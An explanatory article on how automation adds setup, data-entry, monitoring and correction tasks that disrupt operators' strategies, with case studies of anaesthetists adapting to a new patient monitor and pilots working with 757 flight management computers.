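# How automation that adds new tasks disrupts operators' workflows and strategies

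## How automation adds tasks to a job

Automation means having a machine do work that a person would otherwise do. It usually covers only part of a job, and the person who does the rest must also set up the machine, give it what it needs, watch it and deal with its mistakes. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with tools and machines, have described this pattern since at least 1980, first in cockpits and industrial plants and more recently in office work with generative AI.

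People don't have to push a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, but they do have to lift cables and toys out of its way, free it when it catches on a rug and empty its dust bin. The US National Science Foundation reported on families who lived with a Roomba, one such robot. Some decided that keeping the floor clear was worth the effort because the robot could clean under the furniture. A family in an older house full of fringed rugs concluded that the robot did not suit that kind of house.

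The operator is the person whose work the automation should support, such as a pilot, nurse, anaesthetist or programmer. The primary task is the work the operator is there to do, such as flying the aircraft or treating the patient. An added task is one the operator must do only because the automation is there. Interface management tasks are added tasks that concern the computer's interface rather than the process behind it, such as finding the right display or closing a window that covers it. A strategy is an operator's practised way of choosing, ordering and timing actions to meet the goals of the job. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited time and attention.

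### The replacement assumption

People who design or buy a new device often assume that it will take over one step and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Researchers in the field call this assumption the "substitution myth" (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*). *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes an early version in the work of Paul Fitts, whose 1951 comparison of people and machines became known as the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer using such a list assigns each function of a job to whichever does it better, the person or the machine.

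Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Response to Kaber*, cite a 1985 assessment by Price that found such methods of dividing work between people and machines hard to apply. The methods presumed large stores of data on human performance that designers could adjust to each new system. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to the idea itself, arguing that counting who does what cannot work because automation changes the character of the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. If people's remaining functions change after automation is introduced, the designer has divided the work based on the old job.

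Wiener and Curry (1980) raised the problem early for aviation in *Flight-Deck Automation*. Cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many cockpit functions, and they argued that the question was now whether a function should be automated. They credited the ground proximity warning system with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain, despite pilots' complaints about false alarms, but they doubted that automation could remove human error. One of their examples was the Nord 262, a propeller aircraft with a device that senses a loss of engine power after take-off and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, so that a hurried crew will not shut down the wrong engine. On a flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hose set the device off on an engine that had lost no power. The crew then shut down the other engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific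 with loss of life. The crew made the fatal mistake, but the device had also given them a new problem to diagnose in the first moments of a climb.

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mostly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks that were too hard to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about how to support. The main ones are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in asking the operator to judge whether the computer is controlling the process properly, when the computer was installed because it does this better than the operator. If the computer weighs more variables than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can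 only judge whether the results look acceptable.

In the 2009 chapter *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt trace automation problems to changes in the feedback operators receive, changes in their tasks and how those tasks fit together, and the ways operators respond to both. Automation often removes simple physical work and leaves mental work that looks easy, so organisations put less emphasis on training. In the US Coast Guard's certification exam for radar operators, 75% of the items tested skills that newer equipment had automated. That equipment let mariners follow more ships at once, which required more skill in interpreting the traffic, but few of the exam's items tested that skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) extends the argument to generative AI, citing work by Simkute and colleagues in which knowledge workers shift from producing content to evaluating it.

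The replacement assumption is less wrong for some devices than for others. Wiener and Curry mention the yaw damper, which suppresses a side-to-side oscillation of the aircraft that is usually too fast for a pilot to control. It is built into the aircraft and the crew do not regulate it, so it gives them almost nothing to do. Automation adds tasks when operators must instruct it, monitor it or take responsibility for what it does.

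### Five kinds of added task

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists the demands that new computer systems place on their operators, from initialising a device to keeping track of what it is doing. These demands fall into five kinds: setting up, supplying data, monitoring, interpreting and correcting.

Operators have to set up a device before it does any useful work. Woods and colleagues describe a controller that regulated the drip of heart and blood-pressure drugs during cardiac surgery. Anaesthetists had to assemble it in a complicated series of steps and enter a target rate in drops per minute. One operation could need up to six controllers. Several times, incorrect assembly or a device fault caused a drug to flow into a patient while the anaesthetist believed the controller was off.

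Errors in supplying data, a seemingly clerical task, can cause problems much later. Wiener and Curry report that an airline crew in the southern hemisphere entered their starting position into the navigation computer as a northern latitude. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the error before take-off. The crew could not reset the system in flight and had to turn back.

Monitoring means checking that the automation is still doing what it should. Bainbridge argued from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

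Interpreting means working out how far to trust the machine's output. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes interviews with 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. Unlike pathologists who read slides unaided, they needed to learn the network's strengths and weaknesses. They also wanted to know what its designers had built it to do and what data they had trained it on.

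Automation can add the task of correcting the machine's mistakes. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded the screens and keystrokes of 48 professionals, hired through a freelance marketplace, as they did 16 computer tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. Using AI for particular steps within an existing workflow sped the work up by 24.3%. Using it to automate the work changed the workflow and slowed people down by 17.7%, largely because they spent time verifying and debugging. The workers chose their own tools, so those who delegated more may have differed in other ways from those who delegated less. The figures also describe the AI tools of 2025.

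With generative AI, monitoring, interpreting and correcting tend to merge into one continuous task. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the resulting strain "verification fatigue". It also describes work that mostly goes unnoticed, such as clearing up an AI system's misunderstandings and repairing the workflows it has disrupted.

### How an added task disrupts a strategy

Even a short added task can make an operator's strategy unworkable if it takes attention the strategy needs, interrupts a practised sequence, comes at a bad moment or removes a cue the operator relies on. How long a task takes is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does.

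The simplest thing automation can add to a job is another demand on the operator's attention. Wiener and Curry observed that pilots generally do many of their tasks one at a time, especially when a task is unusual. A pilot absorbed in a difficult navigation manoeuvre may stop controlling airspeed. A device that needs attention at that point takes it from another task, and its help may not make up for the loss. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance. The operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

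Practised sequences are easy to disrupt because each action prepares the next. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly and with as few actions as possible, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. According to Bainbridge, an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than one who generates the sequence unaided. A prompt or data-entry screen in the middle of a sequence is similarly disruptive because the operator has to remember where they stopped and return to that point.

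The timing of added tasks matters because workload comes in peaks. Wiener coined the term "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces work when the operator has little to do and adds to it when the operator is busiest. Woods and colleagues explain that this happens often because when a patient deteriorates or an approach gets complicated, the operator needs more information and has more to communicate, and so has to use the device more just as the primary task gets harder. Average workload doesn't reveal the problem, because a device can reduce the total work of a flight and still overload the crew in the last minutes before landing, when Lee and Seppelt find pilots dividing their time between landing procedures, radio and programming the flight computer. The drug controllers in cardiac surgery had the same fault. They gave the most alarms and were hardest to troubleshoot as the patient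 came off the heart-lung machine, which was also when the anaesthetist most needed them to work.

The effects of clumsy automation can last for days and involve a whole crew. Lee and Seppelt note that cargo ships and tankers can sail with 8 to 12 people where they once needed 30 to 40. Automation makes the open-ocean part of the voyage easier, so owners cut the crew to match, but the smaller crew then has to handle the work in port.

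When automation removes cues that operators used to notice without effort, it can add the task of looking for that information. Such tasks are the hardest to notice because they aren't on anyone's list of duties. When paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. Lee and Seppelt write that, at best, such operators must relearn how to control the plant; at worst, the new displays lack the information they need to diagnose a failure. Paper charts on ships had helped mariners in a similar way, because plotting a position together gave them a chance to check each other's work and admit doubts.

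### How operators adapt

When a device disrupts their work, operators usually adapt either the device or their own strategies. In system tailoring, they change the device or its setup so that their existing strategies still work, as when a nurse keeps a monitor fixed on one familiar screen. In task tailoring, they change their strategies to fit the device's limits, as when a nurse learns to clear the monitor's windows before a busy period. Both terms come from a study of anaesthetists who received a new patient monitor.

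A workaround is a way of doing a job that departs from the device's intended use. Woods and colleagues describe operators who learned to trick automation into silencing nuisance alarms. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Some of these adaptations work in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones. Woods and colleagues point out that the adaptations also hide a device's problems from its designers, because operators are responsible for the result and so work to make an awkward device run smoothly. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a device has added no burden.

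Added tasks often occur alongside two other problems of automation, skill loss and over-reliance. Operators lose skills they no longer use, as when pilots who depend on the autopilot become worse at flying by hand. They over-rely on automation when they trust it to do more than it can. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed an electronic chart for more than 24 hours after the chart had lost its satellite signal, until the ship ran aground.

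### What each research method can establish

Watching operators at their own workplace, with real patients or passengers, is the best way to find out which added tasks occur, when they occur and how people handle them. The devices that Woods and colleagues studied more or less met the usual guidelines for interface design, so they would probably have passed an evaluation at a desk, and their faults became visible only in use. Field observation is weaker for comparing devices, because staff, caseload and training may all change along with the device, and serious failures are too rare to wait for. An observer can show that alarms cluster at the busiest phase of an operation, but will struggle to say how much worse the new device is than the old one.

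A simulator lets researchers give every operator the same situation, including emergencies that nobody could stage in reality. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulated mission with the targeting done by hand, partly automated or fully automated. They always did the tracking and monitoring by hand, so the study could test how automating the targeting affected those tasks. However, Bainbridge observes that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and pilots in a simulator have reason to expect that something will go wrong.

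Gouraud and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which non-pilots did a simplified flight task. When participants watched for engine faults by hand, they caught more than 70%. When automation did the watching and they had to supervise it while also tracking a target and managing fuel, they caught far fewer. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task, which suggests that competition between tasks caused the lapses, rather than dull watching alone. But these participants had not spent years developing flying strategies, so the experiment could not show what happens when automation disrupts such strategies, which researchers would need to study in people who already know the job.

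## A new patient monitor in cardiac surgery

Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, studied skilled anaesthetists who had to switch from a set of familiar instruments to a single computerised monitor. They analysed 22 heart and chest operations. Most involved cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a heart-lung machine takes over the patient's circulation while the surgeon works on the heart. Cook and Woods classed the monitor as clumsy automation because it gave the anaesthetists new mental and physical work, which tended to come when they were busiest.

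Many of the details appear in an earlier paper that the two wrote with Elizabeth McColligan and Michael Howie for NASA's *Fourth Annual Workshop on Space Operations Applications and Research (SOAR '90)* (1991). They wrote about anaesthesia for a spaceflight workshop because they thought a space station might carry similar monitors.

### One screen in place of several instruments

During heart surgery, the anaesthetist watches the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and other signs, and gives drugs to keep them at the right level. Each of the old instruments had its own fixed display and controls. Anaesthetists knew these instruments well and could check a reading by looking at the right one.

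The new monitor put the readings on one colour screen with several windows. It recognised each sensor module, arranged the display, stored past readings and calculated values that combined several measurements. Users could choose the order of the readings and gave instructions through menus that appeared one line at a time at the bottom of the screen. Almost all the major makers of medical monitors had developed similar systems.

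Woods and colleagues explain that manufacturers like this kind of design because they can sell one machine to operating rooms, intensive care units and nursing homes if its software includes the functions each needs. The anaesthetist then has to deal with options meant for everyone else. The screen can also show only a small part of what the machine holds, which Woods and colleagues call the keyhole effect. With the old instruments, an anaesthetist could glance from one reading to another. On the new monitor, they might have to remember where a reading was and press several keys to see it, and the window that opened could cover something else they needed.

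### How the researchers followed the work

From the first day the hospital used the monitors, a physician watched at least two operations a week for several months and recorded what the anaesthetists did. The researchers then coded these records, noting how people used the monitor, who used it and what was happening in the operation at the time.

Cook and Woods used process tracing, which means reconstructing how someone dealt with a problem from the actions an observer can see. They could infer little from a keypress alone, but if an anaesthetist closes one window to get back to the blood pressure graph when the operation calls for both displays, they can infer that the monitor has separated two pieces of information that the anaesthetist uses together.

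The method works best while a device is new. The NASA paper notes that once operators are skilled with a device, an observer can no longer easily tell which tasks they added or changed.

### Where the added tasks fell

The first added task was setting up the monitor, which took between 20 and 60 keypresses across at least seven main menu branches. This came as the patient entered the operating room, when the anaesthetist was already very busy. The monitor also sometimes crashed during an operation, and someone then had to repeat the whole setup, even in a critical period.

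Once the monitor was running, the anaesthetist had to set up a usable display of the patient's blood pressure. The standard display drew each waveform, the moving line that traces every heartbeat, in a separate strip with no scale. This fitted the most waveforms on the screen without overlap, but it left out information that anaesthetists wanted. Every user immediately opened another window that plotted the pressures on a graph with a scale, and worked to keep it on the screen throughout the operation.

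The monitor also displayed blood pressure as numbers with three significant digits. When the pressure changed quickly, the waveform changed at once, but the numbers, which were averages, lagged by 20 to 30 seconds. Rapid changes are fairly common in heart surgery, so anaesthetists relied on the waveforms and had little use for the extra precision.

The most awkward added task was measuring cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute. The anaesthetist had to open a special window, and the monitor then automatically removed the blood pressure graph and went back to showing the strips without a scale. The old instruments were separate machines, so they had shown blood pressure and cardiac output at the same time. The new monitor also took considerably longer to make each measurement, whereas anaesthetists could get several readings in quick succession from the old instrument.

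### Coming off bypass

The new monitor caused particular difficulty when the patient came off bypass and the heart took over from the heart-lung machine. The anaesthetist then needs to follow blood pressure and cardiac output together. Blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the blood vessels resist the flow, so a low pressure reading alone doesn't show what has gone wrong.

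From the NASA paper's general description of the monitor's behaviour, one can follow what the anaesthetist had to do. They start with the blood pressure graph on the screen and give drugs to support the heart. To find out how much blood the heart is now pumping, they open the cardiac output window, and the graph disappears. While they wait for the slow measurement, they can still see the pressure waveform, but without its scale. If the pressure suddenly falls, the waveform changes shape immediately, but the number beside it can be up to half a minute out of date.

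When the cardiac output reading arrives, the anaesthetist has to clear its window to see the pressure graph again. If they then change a drug and want to know its effect on cardiac output, they must repeat the same steps. The steps take few keypresses, but the anaesthetist has to think about the screen while also judging whether the patient's heart can cope on its own.

The new monitor required anaesthetists to switch between windows, which the old instruments had not. Early in the study, they often left the cardiac output window open long after they had finished with it, and so went without the graph they had set up. They got better at switching once they understood that one window replaced the other.

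### Changing the monitor to fit the work

The anaesthetists began with system tailoring, mostly by trying to make the new monitor resemble the old instruments. They avoided setup work by leaving it to the operating room's technicians. They also kept some of the old monitors, which were quick to set up, for the patient's heart trace, blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. These were a useful backup if the new monitor crashed, but the researchers think they also preserved part of the familiar system. Over time, the anaesthetists began to connect some of the new monitor's sensors, such as the one for blood oxygen, early in the operation. They were still relying on the old heart monitor when the observations ended.

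Anaesthetists also made little use of the new monitor's flexibility. Woods and colleagues report that the anaesthetists settled on a fixed layout and learned standard routes through the menus to avoid getting lost. A map of about half the menus marks the options physicians chose during the first three months and shows how they gave up functions to keep the monitor simple.

The fixed layout worked well in most heart operations, partly by luck. When the team measured three blood pressures and cardiac output, the pressure graph covered the four strips for those readings, and everything else stayed visible. In some lung operations, however, the team measured only one pressure. The monitor then moved the other readings up into the space below that pressure reading, where the graph hid them.

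The staff first tried to solve this by moving the other readings above the blood pressure. This made everything visible, but the readings were no longer where anaesthetists and surgeons expected them, and unrelated traces separated the blood pressure from the heart trace. After the staff abandoned this arrangement, technicians found that the monitor reserved a strip for any pressure module they plugged in, even one not connected to the patient. Adding these sham modules let them get the layout they wanted.

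System tailoring of this kind can last because most of the work comes at the start. Someone has to work out a good arrangement only once if the device can save its settings and the hospital keeps staff who understand the arrangement. According to the NASA paper, the arrangement then becomes a routine that people follow without remembering the reason for it. That could cause trouble with something like a sham module, because a new technician who finds it connected to nothing might reasonably unplug it.

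### Changing the work to fit the monitor

No layout showed the pressure graph and the cardiac output window together, so anaesthetists had to turn to task tailoring. They learned to switch between the two windows in time to keep track of the patient's blood pressure. They also did as much of their work with the monitor as they could during quiet periods.

Anaesthetists already knew how to move work out of busy periods, for example by drawing drugs into syringes well before an operation starts. Working ahead also helped with arranging the screen, but not with measuring cardiac output, because an early reading doesn't show how the heart is doing now. Anaesthetists became quicker at switching windows, but throughout the study they still had to do it in the most demanding parts of the operation.

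The NASA paper also suggests that anaesthetists may have measured cardiac output less often and used it less in managing patients, because measuring it had become slower and meant losing the pressure graph. This change would be less visible than the extra keypresses but would matter more, because it would change the information behind their decisions. But the paper gives no counts of measurements before and after the new monitor, so this remains a plausible guess.

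Some of the adaptations were brittle, which is Woods and colleagues' term for adaptations that fail in unusual conditions. Having technicians set up the new monitor saved the anaesthetist work at the start of an operation, but if it crashed, the whole setup might have to be repeated at a much worse time. The old monitors were more useful during a crash because they kept working independently.

Hospitals may not learn much from such failures. Woods and colleagues describe a review of all the incidents in one medical service over six months. When an incident involved a clumsy computer system, the hospital's own inquiry rarely considered the system's design. It focused on the people involved and how they should work around the problem in future.

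### What the study can and cannot establish

Cook and Woods's study is strong evidence that the new monitor added tasks, that many of them came at bad times, and that anaesthetists changed both the monitor and their own work in response. It can't establish that the monitor harmed patients or increased the total amount of work, because Cook and Woods did not measure patient outcomes and had no control group of operations with the old instruments. The old instruments probably had faults too, which anaesthetists had long been used to.

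Some findings also depend less on interpretation than others. Anyone with the same monitor could count the keypresses or check that the cardiac output window removed the pressure graph. The claim that anaesthetists were preserving old strategies is an inference from their behaviour. It is a good one, since they went to some trouble to restore the old arrangement and rejected a layout that showed every reading in the wrong place. But another observer might have given more weight to their unfamiliarity with the machine.

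*Adapting to new technologies in the operating room* (AHRQ PSNet, 2015), on the US government's patient safety website, acknowledges that this is one example but describes its lessons as applicable to most new technology. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from one type of monitor in one group of operating rooms. A device that hides one reading to show another will cause similar trouble wherever people need both at once. Separate studies would be needed to find out how many devices do this and how much it matters.

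### Drug-infusion devices

The drug controllers that the same research group studied in cardiac surgery were harder to adapt to than the monitor. Woods and colleagues found that the devices gave little sign of whether they were delivering a drug. One fault could produce several alarm messages, depending on settings that the controller did not display. After a series of alarms, an anaesthetist often couldn't tell whether the patient had received any of the drug in the meantime.

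Anaesthetists knew that the controllers were easy to set up wrongly, but their precautions were largely ineffective. When controllers that were supposed to be off delivered drugs, sometimes in large amounts, the anaesthetists did not realise where the drugs were coming from. They saw the changes in the patients' condition and treated them by other means, and none of the patients came to harm. Experience helped much less with the controllers than with the monitor, because the controllers hid the problem itself, whereas people using the monitor could see that the pressure graph had gone and look for a way to get it back.

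In *Integrating Cognitive and Collective Aspects of Work in Evaluating Technology*, Nyssen (2004) reports on a more advanced infusion device and a surgical robot, which she and her colleagues observed for more than 600 hours in total. The anaesthetist entered the patient's age and weight and a target blood concentration of the anaesthetic propofol, and the infusion device calculated how fast to deliver the drug. Anaesthetists generally liked the device. A wheel let them quickly deepen or lighten the anaesthesia, and they could lower the target concentration, which they couldn't do with injections by hand.

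However, they had to program the device at the beginning of the operation, when they already had many other things to do. In some emergencies they gave up on it. The device also required them to think in a new unit. They were used to calculating doses by the patient's weight and still did so for every other drug. Nyssen often saw them make mistakes when converting between the two systems. The hospital introduced a new protocol to help them.

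Propofol also disrupted the timing of anaesthetists' work. They have to coordinate the effects of several drugs with the surgeon's actions and the patient's condition, which requires knowing how long each drug lasts. Propofol wears off quickly, so they had to plan pain relief for when the patient was waking up, which is already a critical time. It also lowers blood pressure, so they had to watch blood pressure more closely. Nyssen recorded several timing errors when the device was first in use, as anaesthetists adapted their old strategies to the new drug.

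Nyssen concludes that the drug, which the hospital had introduced together with the device, changed the anaesthetists' thinking more than the device did. The device brought the extra programming and the new unit, but anaesthetists had to watch blood pressure and plan for a shorter effect because of the drug. This makes the device a less clear example of automation adding work, since some of the same problems would have arisen if anaesthetists had started giving propofol by hand.

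Her team evaluated the device one month after it arrived and again after three months, to separate early difficulties from lasting ones. By then it was too late to change the design, so the hospital could only improve its procedures and training.

### Surgical robots

The robot in Nyssen's study changed the work of the whole operating team. Nyssen and her colleagues watched operations for acid reflux at a hospital in Brussels. Surgeons had previously done these by laparoscopy, inserting a camera and long instruments through small openings in the abdomen. With the robot, the surgeon sat at a distance from the patient and controlled the instruments through a computer. The robot gave the surgeon a three-dimensional view and restored hand movements that the long instruments had made impossible.

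The surgery took about as long as conventional laparoscopy, not counting the time needed to install the robot under a technician's supervision. The robot also added a task during the operation. Its camera had such a narrow field of view that the surgeon kept having to stop cutting to reposition it. Nyssen suggests that these interruptions, and the lack of an overall view, may have contributed to bleeding that led surgeons to switch to the conventional method. The robot's bulky arms made that switch awkward, and she expected them to delay it when time mattered most.

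In a conventional operation, the assistant stands opposite the surgeon, watches, and can often hand over an instrument before the surgeon asks for it. With the robot, the surgeon worked away from the table and had to put more of these requests into words. The surgeon also saw a three-dimensional picture, while everyone else saw a flat one. Nyssen describes the assistant's role as closer to that of a technician who carries out orders. Her comparison of what the team said is based on one operation of each type, with the same surgeon and team, so it illustrates the change but does not reliably show its size.

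More than 20 years later, some nurses had the opposite problem of too little to do. Ellwart, Birke and Paul (2026), in *Shifting Skills in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, studied operating room nurses who worked with the da Vinci robot, whose instruments the surgeon still controls by hand from a console. One nurse said she had not chosen the job to be "bored by watching robotic arms during surgery". Earlier studies had found that nurses felt less workload when the robot left them with fewer tasks. Ellwart and colleagues point out that having fewer tasks can also make the work more monotonous and leave nurses using their professional skills less, including noticing a change in the operation and anticipating what will happen next.

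Researchers compared two surgical units in one hospital, using a group interview with five nurses and 36 surveys completed after operations. When nurses had more varied tasks and used more of their skills, they tended to see the job as more sustainable over a long career. Nurses also judged their tasks differently depending on how much they wanted to develop in their work. These are correlations in a small sample, and the study did not test whether bored nurses miss more problems or leave the profession sooner. But both units had the same robot, and nurses in one had more to do because the units divided the work differently.

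## Flight management computers in airline cockpits

Researchers have asked airline pilots about flight management computers since the 1980s. One study followed the same pilots from their first day of training until more than a year after they began flying the aircraft. By comparison, Cook and Woods followed anaesthetists for several months after a new monitor arrived.

### What the computer does and what it needs from pilots

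A flight management computer stores the planned route, tracks the aircraft's position and steers through the autopilot. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, explain that on the Boeing 757 and 767 it can guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off until the aircraft is slowing down on the runway. In a talk printed in Morello's *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* (1990), Boeing said the computer's three purposes were to supply a map, save fuel and reduce crew errors.

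Pilots type the route into the flight management computer using a keypad with a small screen. They can also turn knobs on a separate panel to set a heading, speed or altitude directly. The autopilot follows the heading on the knob in heading mode and the stored route in route mode. Climbs and descents have their own modes, and a small display shows which modes are on.

Pilots do most of their typing into the flight management computer at the gate. *Transition to Glass* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1999), by Earl Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses, is a study of Continental Airlines pilots. "Glass" refers to computer screens in place of dials. One pilot needed 10 to 15 minutes to load the computer properly and saw many chances to make a mistake. Another complained of having to enter the descent winds twice.

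The pilots then have to check each other's entries. Several of the Continental pilots found this difficult because they couldn't easily see what their colleague was typing. If a controller changes the route during the flight, the crew must enter and check the change.

Pilots also have to keep track of what the system will do next, because it sometimes changes mode without their command. During a descent, for example, the 757 could stop following the computer's calculated path and hold a speed instead. One pilot wrote that the 737-300 displayed a message when it could not keep to the path, whereas the 757 only changed a label on the mode display. Another pilot missed a mode change while talking to the company by radio, and so was not watching the altitude limits on the way down.

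Because pilots remain responsible for the descent, many do the computer's work as well as their own. One pilot described how, in the DC-9, he or she would work out when to start down, set a rate of descent or a speed, and watch it. In the 757, the pilot still made this calculation but then had to compare it with the computer's, start down at the right moment, and check the speed, engine power and map. The pilot found flying the plane easier than operating the computer.

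### A late change of runway

Suppose a 757 is descending towards Los Angeles and the crew have prepared to land on runway 25L. The controller moves them to 24R, on the other side of the airport. Each runway has an instrument landing system, a radio beam that the aircraft can follow to the ground. One pilot is flying while the other monitors and handles the radio.

| | Following the new beam without the computer | Extra work to update the computer |
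|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying | Turns to the assigned heading, controls height and speed, calls for flaps, joins the new beam | Checks the proposed route on the map, agrees to it, selects the right mode and checks that it has engaged |
| Monitoring pilot | Answers the controller, finds the chart for 24R, tunes the beam's frequency and sets its course, moves the flaps, reads the checklist | Finds the right page, selects 24R, removes or reconnects leftover points on the route, checks altitudes and speeds, asks the other pilot to confirm, activates the change |

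Airlines differ on who does the typing, but the tasks are much the same. In an older aircraft, the crew does only the tasks in the middle column. A 757 crew can also land safely by doing only those tasks, but the map will keep showing the route to the wrong runway. To use the map and the computer's guidance, they also have to do all the tasks in the right-hand column.

Pilots have little time to attend to the flight management computer during an approach. At 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet, the aircraft covers about four nautical miles a minute. The crew are also slowing the aircraft, extending the flaps, looking for other aircraft and answering the radio. This is clumsy automation because the crew must give the computer the most attention when the approach has just become more complicated.

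A Continental captain described a change of this kind at Los Angeles. The new approach required little more than dialling in the frequency for runway 24R, but the first officer felt he had to reprogram the computer. He was so absorbed that he did not respond when the captain repeatedly asked him to set the frequency. The captain had to fly the aircraft, talk on the radio and set the flaps without help. When the first officer looked up, he seemed surprised at how close they were to landing.

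Another crew had trouble changing the autopilot's mode. They had already set all three of their 757's autopilots to follow the beam to runway 25L when the controller moved them to 24R and told them to stay at 4,000 feet until they reached the new beam. They selected heading mode, but the aircraft did not respond, so after about five seconds they disconnected the autopilots and flew by hand. Otherwise, the aircraft would have continued down the old beam and left its assigned altitude. The crew had never practised changing runways at that stage of an approach.

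Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* cites a sudden runway change as a case in which flight management systems can increase workload. The most serious example is American Airlines Flight 965, a 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew had accepted a new runway although they were unsure of their position and had not settled how they would fly the approach. Wiener, Chute and Moses argue that the crew relied too much on the automation when flying by hand with basic instruments would have been enough. The accident shows how badly a crew can lose track of their position with a working computer, though not how often runway changes lead to trouble.

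### Two surveys of 757 crews

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on three years of research with 757 crews at two US airlines. Wiener asked pilots about training, errors, workload, attitudes to automation, and how the 757 compared with aircraft they had flown before. His questionnaire included 36 statements that pilots rated from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Most of the pilots had not flown an automated aircraft before the 757, and by the second round of questions half had flown it for more than 1,100 hours.

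The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. They split almost evenly over the statement that automation does not reduce total workload because there is more to monitor. They also divided sharply over whether there were still modes and features they did not understand. Average scores would have made the pilots look indifferent on both questions.

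In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, a summary for a 1989 conference, Wiener concluded that cockpit automation could increase or reduce workload. Pilots did less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between options, and they had less time to look outside near airports. Air traffic control also limited their use of the 757's features, especially the one that manages climbs and descents.

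In 1998, Hutchins and colleagues surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a different airline, using 15 of Wiener's statements, some slightly reworded, and a new one about checking the mode display. Of 2,909 pilots, 562 returned usable answers. This low response rate may over-represent pilots with strong opinions. The respondents had spent an average of about 3,000 hours in automated aircraft.

The 1998 pilots rated statements about automation on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. On average, they agreed most strongly that they used automation mainly because it helped them get the job done (3.84). They also agreed that it freed them from routine work so that they could manage the flight (3.79), and mildly disagreed that it did not reduce total workload (2.69). But they were neutral on whether they made fewer errors than in older aircraft (3.02), and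 they tended to agree that the automation still surprised them (3.37).

The 1998 pilots were more negative than Wiener's about data entry. Both groups were divided on whether setting up and managing the automation took more time than flying by hand or with a plain autopilot would have, but Wiener's pilots leaned towards disagreeing and the 1998 pilots towards agreeing. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that the second airline may have had different policies, or that busier skies had come to require more reprogramming in flight. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, since the 1998 pilots had more than twice as much experience in the aircraft.

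Within the 1998 group, however, pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to report surprises, misunderstood modes or long set-up times. They may have learned better strategies. Some pilots who disliked the automation may also have moved to other aircraft, leaving the more contented ones to accumulate the hours.

Total flying experience had a different effect. Pilots with more hours in all aircraft were more likely to think that automation did not reduce workload and that it made straying from an assigned altitude easier. Hutchins and colleagues think this may be because strategies for holding an altitude in a traditional aircraft do not always work in a computerised one. Another possible explanation for the workload finding is that most of the pilots with very long careers were captains, who have many duties that automation doesn't affect.

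Pilots' opinions about workload depend heavily on what they flew before and where they fly now. In a 1991 simulator experiment, Wiener and colleagues removed one of these differences by having crews fly the same flight in either a DC-9 or the MD-88, a later, computerised version. The MD-88 crews reported slightly more workload, and their errors were neither more nor less severe. This is modest evidence that the computer doesn't always reduce workload, but it comes from one flight and two types of aircraft.

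### How pilots rearranged their work

Pilots cannot redesign the cockpit, so they mostly had to change their own strategies, which is called task tailoring. Many of the Continental pilots tried to do as much as possible in advance. One did most of the work before the flight to have more time to watch and manage the rest of it. Another recommended discussing several possible approaches ahead of time for airports with low visibility.

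Like the anaesthetists, flight crews can prepare only so much in advance. They can load the runway they expect, but the controller may assign a different one. One pilot therefore wanted to receive the airport's recorded information from farther away, because knowing earlier which runways were in use would let the crew do more of the typing at cruising altitude, where they had time to spare.

Crews also divided the work differently. The usual advice was for one pilot to program the computer while the other flew and watched, and for each to announce any change. Crews found this hard to keep up. Several Continental pilots wanted a firmer rule about who should do the programming, especially below 10,000 feet. Some captains typed when it was not their job, and some pilots felt embarrassed to call out commands for things they were used to doing themselves.

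A pilot's report to NASA's confidential reporting system describes what can happen when both pilots work on the computer. A pilot in training and an instructor were cleared to descend to 24,000 feet by a certain point. The trainee started down before programming the restriction and accidentally selected 10,000 feet. Both pilots then looked down at the computer. When the controller asked for their altitude, they were passing through 22,000 feet. No other aircraft appeared to be in the way.

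When time is short, pilots can switch to a simpler mode. One Continental pilot who felt overwhelmed by late runway or route changes usually went back to dialling in headings, then updated the computer when there was time. This strategy is sensible because it keeps the aircraft under control while postponing the added task. Another pilot thought training should teach pilots to use the knobs first below 10,000 feet.

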